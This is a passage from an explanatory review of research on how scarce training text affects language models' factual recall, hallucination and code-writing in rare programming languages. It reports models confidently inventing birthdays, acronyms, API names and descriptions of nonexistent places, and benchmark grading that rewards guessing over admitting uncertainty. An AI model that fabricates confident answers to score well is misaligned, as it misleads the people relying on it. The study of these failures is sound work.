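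Zhang and colleagues found that the common answer displaced the rare one more often when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. In the North Korea question, "singer" is one of seven tokens. They found the same effect of frequency when they compared an OLMo model's answers with counts from its public training text.

In overshadowing, a common association may prevent a model from storing a rarer fact as well as from recalling it. In controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave models the opening of a rare statement just as it had appeared in training, and the models still often produced the common ending. By Calderon and colleagues' test, those models hadn't encoded the rare statement.

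Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, provide more direct evidence that possible answers compete when a model responds. They studied 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In about two fifths of the errors made by two Llama 3.1 models, the right first token was among the more likely candidates, but the model chose another. Supplying the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. This range counts only answers of two or more tokens, so the hint never gave away the whole answer.

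Even a partial hint provides information. Someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after learning that it begins with "P". To control for this, Sok and colleagues also supplied wrong first tokens, comparable to "L" for London, that led to the same type of answer and that the model had rated about as likely as the right one. They used only questions where the right first token wasn't among the model's more likely candidates. The four models they tested continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These models evidently had some information about many of the answers, but the preference is modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably good guesses from the hint.

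Answers also compete when more than one has support in the training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested 32 models on 1,094 questions for which reliable sources give different answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The three best models gave at least one of the reported answers to about 97–98% of the questions, but gave all the reported answers to only about half.

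The researchers counted the documents for each answer in a public web corpus. A higher count for the less common answer was associated with a larger share of complete responses, while a higher count for the dominant answer was associated mainly with responses that left the other out. Thinking raised the share of complete responses by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered it slightly for two small Qwen models. In two cases the researchers examined, thinking led a model to treat one answer as the consensus and drop the other.

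### Missing knowledge or failed recall?

If a model has stored many facts that it can't recall, training should be able to improve its recall without teaching it new facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* by using reinforcement learning to reward models for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning first. They removed any test question about a fact used in the training. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by about 13 to 14 points for two other models of similar size. Given 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually produce the answers that the training later made reliable.

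The same training brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.4% before the training and 4.7% after. The method needs some correct answers to reward, and the original model rarely produced any. This suggests that improving recall is not a realistic way to help small models answer questions about sufficiently obscure facts, though it doesn't prove that the facts were missing from the model.

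For the strongest models, failed recall clearly explains errors on the facts in WikiProfile better than missing knowledge does. Missing knowledge probably explains much more of the error in small models, and presumably in many of the older models that Kandpal and colleagues studied. The two explanations are compatible, because too little training text can keep a model from storing one fact at all and make it store another too weakly to recall.

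WikiProfile provides much less evidence about truly obscure material. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to encode, so that they could also test small models. They took all the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and kept only openings of at least 50 words. Developers often repeat Wikipedia in their training text, so even the facts on a page with few readers may appear many times in that text. The 95–98% is therefore not an estimate of how much strong models encode about niche subjects in general.

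Failed recall may also matter for more obscure facts. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better with thinking on the second most obscure tier of Li's questions. But Li didn't separately test whether the model had encoded those facts.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to other collections of documents, which would include technical manuals. A tester could give a model a page of an S5 manual, cut off just before the meaning of a fault code, and ask it to continue. If the model couldn't complete the page, it probably never encoded the meaning, and thinking would be unlikely to help.

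## What a model says when it does not know

A chatbot that never learned the meaning of an S5 fault code may well give one anyway, as confidently as if it were correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

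### A common form with a rare fact

In biographies, the words after "was born on" are nearly always a date and hardly ever an admission of ignorance, so a model can learn that a date comes next without learning which one. Guessing also gives a lower training loss. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the true date is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it gives 99% to "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates, the loss is about 10.5. The training text contains a date, so training moves the model towards the even spread. When the model writes an answer, it has to pick one date, and nothing in the sentence shows that the date had a probability of 0.3%.

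The same thing can happen with fault codes. Manuals for many other controllers list codes next to short descriptions of faults, so a model can learn what such a description looks like even if it was trained on almost no text about the S5. Acronyms are similar. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The chatbots answered with a statistical term, an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and the fund's initials didn't match, but each read like a name that people might shorten to an acronym.

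### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some base models (models with only pre-training) must hallucinate at a certain minimum rate. Their theorem is about an idealised model and depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often things happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Pre-training tends to produce calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them.

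The other part of the argument is an estimate of how much the corpus leaves out. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about fault codes, and 200 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in it. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain its fact. So the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of stating a fact that isn't in the corpus. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. The unavoidable errors are about these missing facts. An ideal model could still answer correctly about facts it had seen only once.

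A calibrated model has to produce new statements about as often as the source does. For arbitrary facts, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of the new statements will be false. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version extends this to questions and allows the training text to include "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

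- N is the number of training examples.
- s is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N.
- W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions. For birthdays, it is 364.
- δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

If 200 of 1,000 training examples contain a fact that appears only once, s is 0.20. The third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate for a sample this small, and the 20% is only an estimate. With a billion examples and the same s, the third term is 0.005, and a calibrated model must get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong.

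The value of s also depends on whether the 1,000 counts examples or different facts. If 200 of 1,000 different facts appear once and the other 800 appear ten times each, there are 8,200 examples and s is only 2.4%. The theorem assumes that people ask about each fact in proportion to how often it appears in the training text, so common facts count for more in the error rate. An engineer who asks mostly about rare codes should expect a higher error rate.

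The theorem also requires that the training text contain no errors, that there be only one way to write each fact, and that the answers follow no pattern. If a fault code's meaning follows from a numbering scheme, a model could work it out and the bound wouldn't apply. The bound is also a minimum for a perfect learner. Real models can fail to learn facts they have seen several times, as Lu and Zhang's small model did. Kalai and Vempala think limited capacity may also explain why models invent scholarly references, since most real references appear more than once.

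In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When they deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucinations fell by half in some cases.

### Why a model can escape the bound

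The bound doesn't apply to a model that may decline to answer whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than people write it.

Adding "I don't know" replies to the pre-training text wouldn't be enough, because a calibrated model would decline to answer only about as often as such replies appear in that text. Post-training can make a model decline more often, since it doesn't have to preserve calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

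OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says in its summary that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Futurism reports that some experts consider hallucination intrinsic to language models, but the theorem in the 2023 paper doesn't support that view for chatbots, despite the "must" in the paper's title. To abstain at the right times, though, a model needs a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and post-training may damage that signal.

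### Grading that rewards guessing

If chatbots could decline, why do they still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than declining. A penalty for errors changes this. If an answer has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then

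expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

Declining scores zero, so a model should answer only if p is greater than L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure | Expected score when 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 |

The choice of penalty matters much more for rare facts than for popular ones, where a model may be 95% sure and should answer under any of these rules. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there a mildly wrong answer could score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

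On the SimpleQA benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct, so the models were still overconfident.

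The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, it reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

This experiment shows that the grading rule can change which method looks better, but not that grading is the main reason chatbots guess. GPT-5-mini's frequent refusals suggest that a developer can choose to accept a lower accuracy score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models will also learn to produce detailed fabrications if the feedback used in post-training rewards long, confident answers. Changing the public tests would not remove that incentive. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential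 Solutions* (2025) notes that people also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by proving their results for any set of outputs defined as errors.

### Confidence on rare and common questions

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how post-training changes confidence. It compared the base and post-trained versions of five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It defined a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. The increase was large for every model, but its exact size is uncertain, since Mistral-7B's was 14-fold in one comparison and 26-fold in another.

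A more detailed comparison followed one Llama 3.1 model through successive stages of post-training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident correct answers increased more slowly, so the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to about 13% by the last stage. That stage used right-or-wrong rewards, so its effect fits the argument about grading. Huang and colleagues blame preference training more, because it keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers with no upper limit.

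In PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. High confidence is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer about a fairly obscure subject, at least from models of this size.

Huang and colleagues also checked how probable the true answer had been when a model confidently gave a wrong one. For 500 such errors in each of two models, they ranked every token by its probability at the start of the answer and recorded the rank of the true answer's first token.

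| Model and questions | Median rank of the true answer | In the top five | Below rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, long-tail (PopQA) | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, common (TriviaQA) | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen-8B, long-tail (PopQA) | 16 | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen-8B, common (TriviaQA) | 5 | 56% | 6% |

On common questions, the models often came close to giving the true answer. On long-tail questions, the true answer was often so improbable that a model would be unlikely to give it if asked again, especially Mistral-7B. This result is a correlation, and the two sets of questions differ in more than popularity. PopQA's questions come from database entries, while trivia enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's. Comparing popular and rare subjects within PopQA would provide better evidence.

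Asking these models the same question again was a weak check for errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers for each confident error, 68% of the errors came back as the same wrong answer. Some repetition is inevitable, because a model will usually repeat an answer that has a probability near 0.95. The two-answer safeguard should work better on errors where the model is less certain. Telling a model to admit uncertainty also worked poorly. In one test it removed only 5.6% of the confident errors, while the model kept only 65% of its confident correct answers.

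### Why saying more can lower precision

A model asked about one fact can be right, be wrong or decline to answer. When asked for everything it knows about a subject, it can also say more or less. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) made such requests and compared the answers with Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents per subject. Precision is the share of the model's statements that those documents support. Coverage, which the paper calls recall, is the share of the facts in the documents that the model states.

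In one experiment they divided subjects into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements and tested 200 subjects from each.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
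| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

DeepSeek V3.2's results fit the claim that more training text brings better answers. GPT-5.4 stated a larger share of the facts about popular subjects, but a smaller share of its statements had support.

That can happen even if a model knows popular subjects better. Suppose a model can state ten facts about a controller with 90% certainty and ten more with 50% certainty, and that the reference documents contain 40 facts. If it gives only the first ten, about nine will be correct, for a precision of 90% and a coverage of 23%. If it gives all twenty, about 14 will be correct. Coverage rises to 35% and precision falls to 70%, although the model's knowledge is the same. (The figures are invented.)

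Giordano and Razniewski saw this trade-off between coverage and precision when they changed how many facts they asked for. When they asked DeepSeek V3.2 for 5 to 10 facts about popular subjects and one about obscure ones, its precision was 56% and its coverage was 20%. When they asked for 75 to 150 facts about popular subjects and 8 to 15 about obscure ones, precision fell to 31% and coverage rose to 27%. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's thinking setting from low to high had a similar effect. Its answers grew from 11 to 23 statements per subject, coverage rose from 17% to 31%, and precision fell from 71% to 54%.

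The standard prompt may therefore explain much of GPT-5.4's drop. It told models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects but as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which encouraged them to say more where they knew more. The scoring could also contribute. A true statement lowers precision if it isn't in the documents, and 20 documents probably leave out more about a famous subject than about an obscure one. In the main experiment with 20 models, the documents contradicted only 7% of the statements and neither supported nor contradicted 44%.

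All of these subjects have a substantial Wikipedia article, so the least popular group is still better documented than many industrial products. GPT-5.4's 0.69 shouldn't be taken as its precision on the S5's fault codes.

### How often leading models decline

Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it didn't answer correctly. Live in the Future quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. When they didn't give the right answer, GPT-5.5 usually gave a wrong one, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined to answer. These figures are second-hand, and all three companies have since released newer models.

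Subjects that don't exist have no training text at all. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 of them, including the Valdora Strait and the Gulf of Varennes, and told the models to return an empty list for anything they didn't know. GPT-5.4 described 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 described 43 and Llama 4 Scout described 91. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 statements in all, or about 45 for each subject it described.

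A refusal doesn't always mean that a model lacks the information. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 real people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model less likely to discuss people. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 real subjects blank at its lowest thinking setting and only 15 at its highest.

It is less clear whether leading models decline more often on rare subjects than on popular ones. GPT-5.4 had higher precision on the less popular subjects, perhaps because it declines when unsure, while DeepSeek V3.2 had lower precision, perhaps because it answers anyway. But Giordano and Razniewski don't report how many subjects in each popularity group the models left blank, and the AA-Omniscience rates aren't broken down by how obscure the questions are.

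## Programming: common languages, rare languages and how far skill carries over

Programming allows a fairer comparison between popular and rare topics than factual questions do. A researcher can set the same task in two languages, such as sorting a list in Python and in Lua, and run the programs to see which ones work. Using the same task largely solves the problem of finding equally difficult questions about topics with very different amounts of training text. These tests also show whether a model can use what it learned from one language when it writes another, which matters to developers who work in a rare language like Slang.

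### The same tasks in nine languages

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on the same tasks in nine programming languages. Each task describes a small function in English and supplies its opening line, and the model writes the rest. The researchers took 154 tasks from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP, two widely used sets of short exercises, and built a harder set of 227 called McEval-Hard. They ran each model ten times on every task and measured pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single attempt passes all the tests.

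They used the number of public GitHub repositories for each language in July 2025 as a proxy for topic density. They classified Python and Java as high-resource, five others as low-resource, and the new languages Gleam and MoonBit as no-resource. Average pass@1 was 79% for the high-resource languages, 62% for the low-resource ones and 9% for the no-resource ones. The scores below are averages over the four models.

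| Language | Repositories | HumanEval | McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 92% | 77% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 84% | 71% |
| R | 981,000 | 63% | 56% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 81% | 63% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 62% | 49% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 74% | 55% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 67% | 36% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 6% | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 10% | 0.9% |

On HumanEval, the rank correlation between number of repositories and accuracy is 0.80 across all nine languages but −0.10 among the five low-resource ones. As with page views, most of the correlation comes from the extremes. On the harder tasks, the correlation is 0.95 across all nine languages and 0.80 among the low-resource ones, though a correlation based on five languages could easily be due to chance.

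Accuracy falls unevenly as the number of repositories drops. Python has nearly 1,000 times as many repositories as Racket but scores only 24 points higher on HumanEval. Racket has about eight times as many as Gleam and scores 62 points higher. To write short functions in a language, models evidently need some code in it, but far less than Python has.

Part of the drop comes from how new Gleam and MoonBit are. The training data of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, ended in October 2023, and Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024. Before that month GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit ones. Any code the models learned from in these languages might also have been out of date, because both were still changing.

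All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current chatbots can do in these languages. Thinking before answering might shrink the gap for some low-resource languages. On McEval-Hard, GPT-4o scored 24 points lower in Haskell than in Python, while o3-mini, which thinks first, scored only 5 points lower. In Gleam, though, o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o. The two models surely differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that thinking mainly helps a model use information it has stored.

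### Borrowing from a similar language

R has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua, yet the models did better in Lua on all three sets of tasks, except for o3-mini on McEval-Hard. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's resemblance to Python lets a model reuse more of what it learned from Python code, but they didn't test this. The tasks may also favour Lua, because they are general exercises with numbers, lists and text, whereas people mostly use R for statistics.

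Similarity also helps explain the few successes in the newest languages. In one MoonBit task, the model must write a function that computes the volume of a cube. The prompt contains the line that names the function and its input, so the model only has to add `return l * l * l;`, which would also work in Java. On McEval-Hard, where one familiar expression is rarely enough, no model passed more than 1.1% of the tasks in either language.

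Most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, meaning that the code broke the language's grammar and couldn't run. They made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as many as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the other languages they were typically below 10% of failures, except in Java, where they reached about 30%, probably because Java requires so many declarations and modifiers. A programming language's grammar rules are largely arbitrary, so a model that hasn't learned them can only write what would be correct in a related language, and a single wrong symbol makes the whole program fail.

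### Adding the missing text

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models Gleam and MoonBit. This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between languages, because the tasks stay the same and the researchers control the added text.

Adding material to the prompt helped only a little with hard tasks. Including the five most similar functions from a collection of existing code raised GPT-4o's McEval-Hard score from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit but only from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam. Including extracts from the official documentation instead raised the scores to 6.1% and 2.2%. Across the models, examples reduced syntax errors by 15% and documentation by 9%. The researchers also prepared a short manual that covered every feature the tasks required, which no real user could do in advance. With it, Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, still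 solved only 6.6% of the hard tasks in MoonBit and 1.8% in Gleam.

Further training worked much better. The researchers took the base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder and continued its pre-training for five passes through either 28.3 million tokens of Gleam or 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit, including documentation. It then solved 12.5% of the hard Gleam tasks and 25.9% of the hard MoonBit tasks. The researchers then gave it the ability to follow instructions through simple arithmetic on the parameters:

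new model = further-trained base model + (instruction-following version − original base model)

This raised the scores to 26.1% in Gleam and 32.6% in MoonBit. For comparison, the ordinary instruction-following version scored 33.0% in Racket, which has over 50 times as many repositories as MoonBit.

A model can therefore learn a good deal about a language from a small amount of text if it trains on that text in concentrated form. If the MoonBit text were spread through an ordinary corpus of ten trillion tokens, it would make up about one token in 730,000, and the model could lose much of what it learned from each piece before reaching the next. Goldman Sachs has far more Slang code than this experiment used. It is less clear whether the method would work for large programs, since the tasks only involved writing single functions.

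### A large gap between popular languages

One benchmark's results seem to contradict the small difference found between Python and Java. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) set 267 tasks in each of six popular languages. The tasks require the model to organise a program into classes, which group data with the functions that use it. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, solved 48.1% of the Python tasks but only 0.1% to 15.3% of those in Java, JavaScript, C++, C# and PHP.

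The amount of training text is a poor explanation for a gap this large, because Java has 87% as many repositories as Python. There is also no settled order of popularity to compare with the scores. Wang and colleagues list four rankings, and PHP is twelfth in one and fourth in another.

The lowest score is suspicious because it amounts to about a third of one task out of 267, averaged over repeated attempts. GPT-4o solved 12.6% of the HumanEval tasks in MoonBit, a language that hardly appeared in its training data. Those tasks were easier, but it is hard to believe that a related model can barely write a class in one of the world's most widely used languages.

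A more likely cause is how the researchers built the benchmark. They started from Python tasks and translated the descriptions, the tests and the code that checks for required names. A task may require a class and a private function with particular names, and languages mark private functions in different ways, so a correct program could fail because it didn't match the translated check. The researchers did remove 164 tasks that suited other languages badly. Another possible cause is that models get more practice with Python classes in post-training. Without evidence that correct programs in the other languages reliably pass, the result can't show much about whether training text matters.

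### Rare functions in a common language

Even in Python, a program often depends on functions that other people wrote. The set of functions that software offers to other programs is its application programming interface, or API. To delete a message from a cloud service, for example, a developer needs the function's exact name and the inputs it requires. The developer can't work out these facts from knowing Python.

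In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested code-writing models on CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that use Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each task stops just before a call to a particular function. They compared the model's call with a dummy copy of the real function and counted it as valid if it supplied acceptable inputs. They also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public corpus of code.

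| Model | Valid calls, over 100 appearances | 11–100 appearances | 0–10 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |

The Stack v2 is part of StarCoder2's training text, so for the two StarCoder2 models the count is a more direct measure than a proxy. The larger model scored 4 points higher than the smaller one on the common functions and 13 points higher on the rare ones, which fits the finding that extra parameters mostly help with less frequent facts. The errors included functions that don't exist, real functions called with the wrong inputs, and real functions that do something else.

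The results are correlations, and some of the functions were rare because the companies had only just released them. But every task is in Python, so a lack of Python text can't explain these models' trouble with rare functions. A user who asks for code in a common language, for a service that rarely appears in training text, may get code that looks normal except for one invented name.

Documentation helped with rare functions but could harm common ones. With a search tool that found the right page only half the time, GPT-4o's valid calls rose from 39% to 48% for rare functions but fell from 94% to 55% for common ones. The wrong pages apparently led it away from calls it would otherwise have got right. Jain and colleagues then supplied documentation only if the function in the model's first attempt didn't exist or if the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8.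 GPT-4o received documentation for 51% of the rare functions and 3% of the common ones, and its valid calls were 55% for rare functions and 94% for common ones. In this setting, the model's probabilities were evidently a useful sign of when it needed help.

Popularity may also influence which tools a model chooses. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist et al., 2025) found that models often used well-known libraries (collections of ready-made functions), such as NumPy, when the task didn't require them. The models also favoured Python for projects where a faster language would have been better. A developer who doesn't specify a library may therefore get working code that uses the most common one, even if a less common one fits the job better.

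### Questions from Stack Overflow

Programmers also ask chatbots for explanations and help with errors, which automated tests can't grade. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They read every answer and found incorrect information in 52% of them. The study used the 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model that has since been replaced, so the figure is not an estimate of current error rates.

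| Questions | Answers with no errors |
|---|---|
| Most viewed 10% | 55% |
| Average number of views | 46% |
| Least viewed 10% | 42% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 53% |
| Posted after its release | 42% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the effect of popularity is modest. On average, the most viewed questions had nearly 700 times as many views as the least viewed, but only a 13-point advantage. Views are also a rough measure of how much text there is about a question's subject. Age may also matter because the training text contained the older questions along with their accepted answers. It can't have contained the newer ones, but ChatGPT still answered 42% of those without an error, presumably by applying what it had learned from similar questions.

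The kinds of mistakes support this reading. Only 2% of the errors in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, while 48% were faulty logic and 39% were the wrong use of a function or library. GPT-3.5 handled the grammar of the popular languages well and failed more often at interpreting the problem or recalling a specific function.

Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to judge a sample of answers. The programmers could run the code and consult documentation, but they overlooked the errors in 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven said ChatGPT's thorough and readable explanations had persuaded them. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference, though a test with 12 people could easily miss one. The participants had 20 minutes to assess up to eight questions, so a programmer with more time might catch more errors.

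### Esoteric languages, with and without tools

People invent esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program resembles a play. All three can in principle express any computation, but there is very little code written in them for a model to learn from.

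*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 short problems in five esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but scores in the esoteric languages ranged from 0% to 11.2%, and the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. The prompt included documentation for the language. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Even when models could see the result of running their program and try again up to five times, they didn't come close to their Python scores.

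Scarce training text doesn't explain the whole gap, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose and human programmers find them hard too. The number of repositories also doesn't predict the order of the scores. GitHub has 125 repositories labelled Whitespace and 86 labelled Befunge-98, a language in which commands lie on a two-dimensional grid, but all five models scored zero in Whitespace and the study's best result was in Befunge-98.

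A sequel a few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), got a very different result. It tested coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run programs, on four of the five languages. Each agent worked through the 80 problems of a language in one session. It could test its code any number of times and had three chances to pass each problem's six hidden tests.

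| Agent | Average over four languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved none of the Whitespace problems in the first study and all 80 in the second. Its low score without tools therefore can't have been a fixed limit set by the amount of Whitespace code in its training text.

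The two strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. On an early Brainfuck problem, adding two whole numbers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program directly in Brainfuck, which failed. Brainfuck cells hold values only up to 255, so larger numbers have to occupy several cells, and the programmer must keep track of which cell holds which digit. Opus then wrote a small Python library that tracked the cells and generated the Brainfuck code. The resulting 24,500-character program passed every test, and Opus reused the library for later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and their instructions to the agents did not suggest it.

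They then varied what the agents could use to generate Brainfuck.

| Method | Opus 4.6, solved out of 80 | GPT-5.4, solved out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator written in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator written in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator written in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generator allowed | 27 | 29 |

The agents thus did well by turning a problem in a rare language into one in a common language. Some of the drop in the last row may have another cause, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command-line access, which has other uses. Even so, both agents solved about a third of the problems by writing Brainfuck directly, compared with at most 6% for any model in the first study.

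Describing the strategy to weaker agents wasn't enough for them to use it. With written advice based on Opus's work, Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. When the researchers also gave it ready-made Python building blocks, which contained no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. With the same help, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

A model's scores in common programming languages are a poor guide to its scores in rare ones. All six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from popular Python projects. Kimi K2.5 was within 3 points of Opus 4.6 on that benchmark but more than 75 points behind it in the esoteric languages.

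### Why methods carry over better than facts

The same method usually appears in text on many subjects. Python tutorials, Java textbooks and forum posts about C++ all explain how to sort a list, so a model trained on them learns the same basic steps from many sources. The name of a cloud function appears only in text about that function. Training on plenty of text about other languages can therefore improve a model's answers about a rare language, but only for what the languages have in common.

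In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly documents from a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens had influenced two models' answers to factual and simple mathematical questions. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly different documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. In mathematics, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence answers to other questions of the same type. These documents seldom contained the answers, but many showed how to reach them with a formula or a piece of code. The evidence is correlational, and the mathematics was elementary.

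Models have since applied well-documented methods in new ways to prove mathematical results that no earlier text contained. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes five apparently new solutions to open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős.

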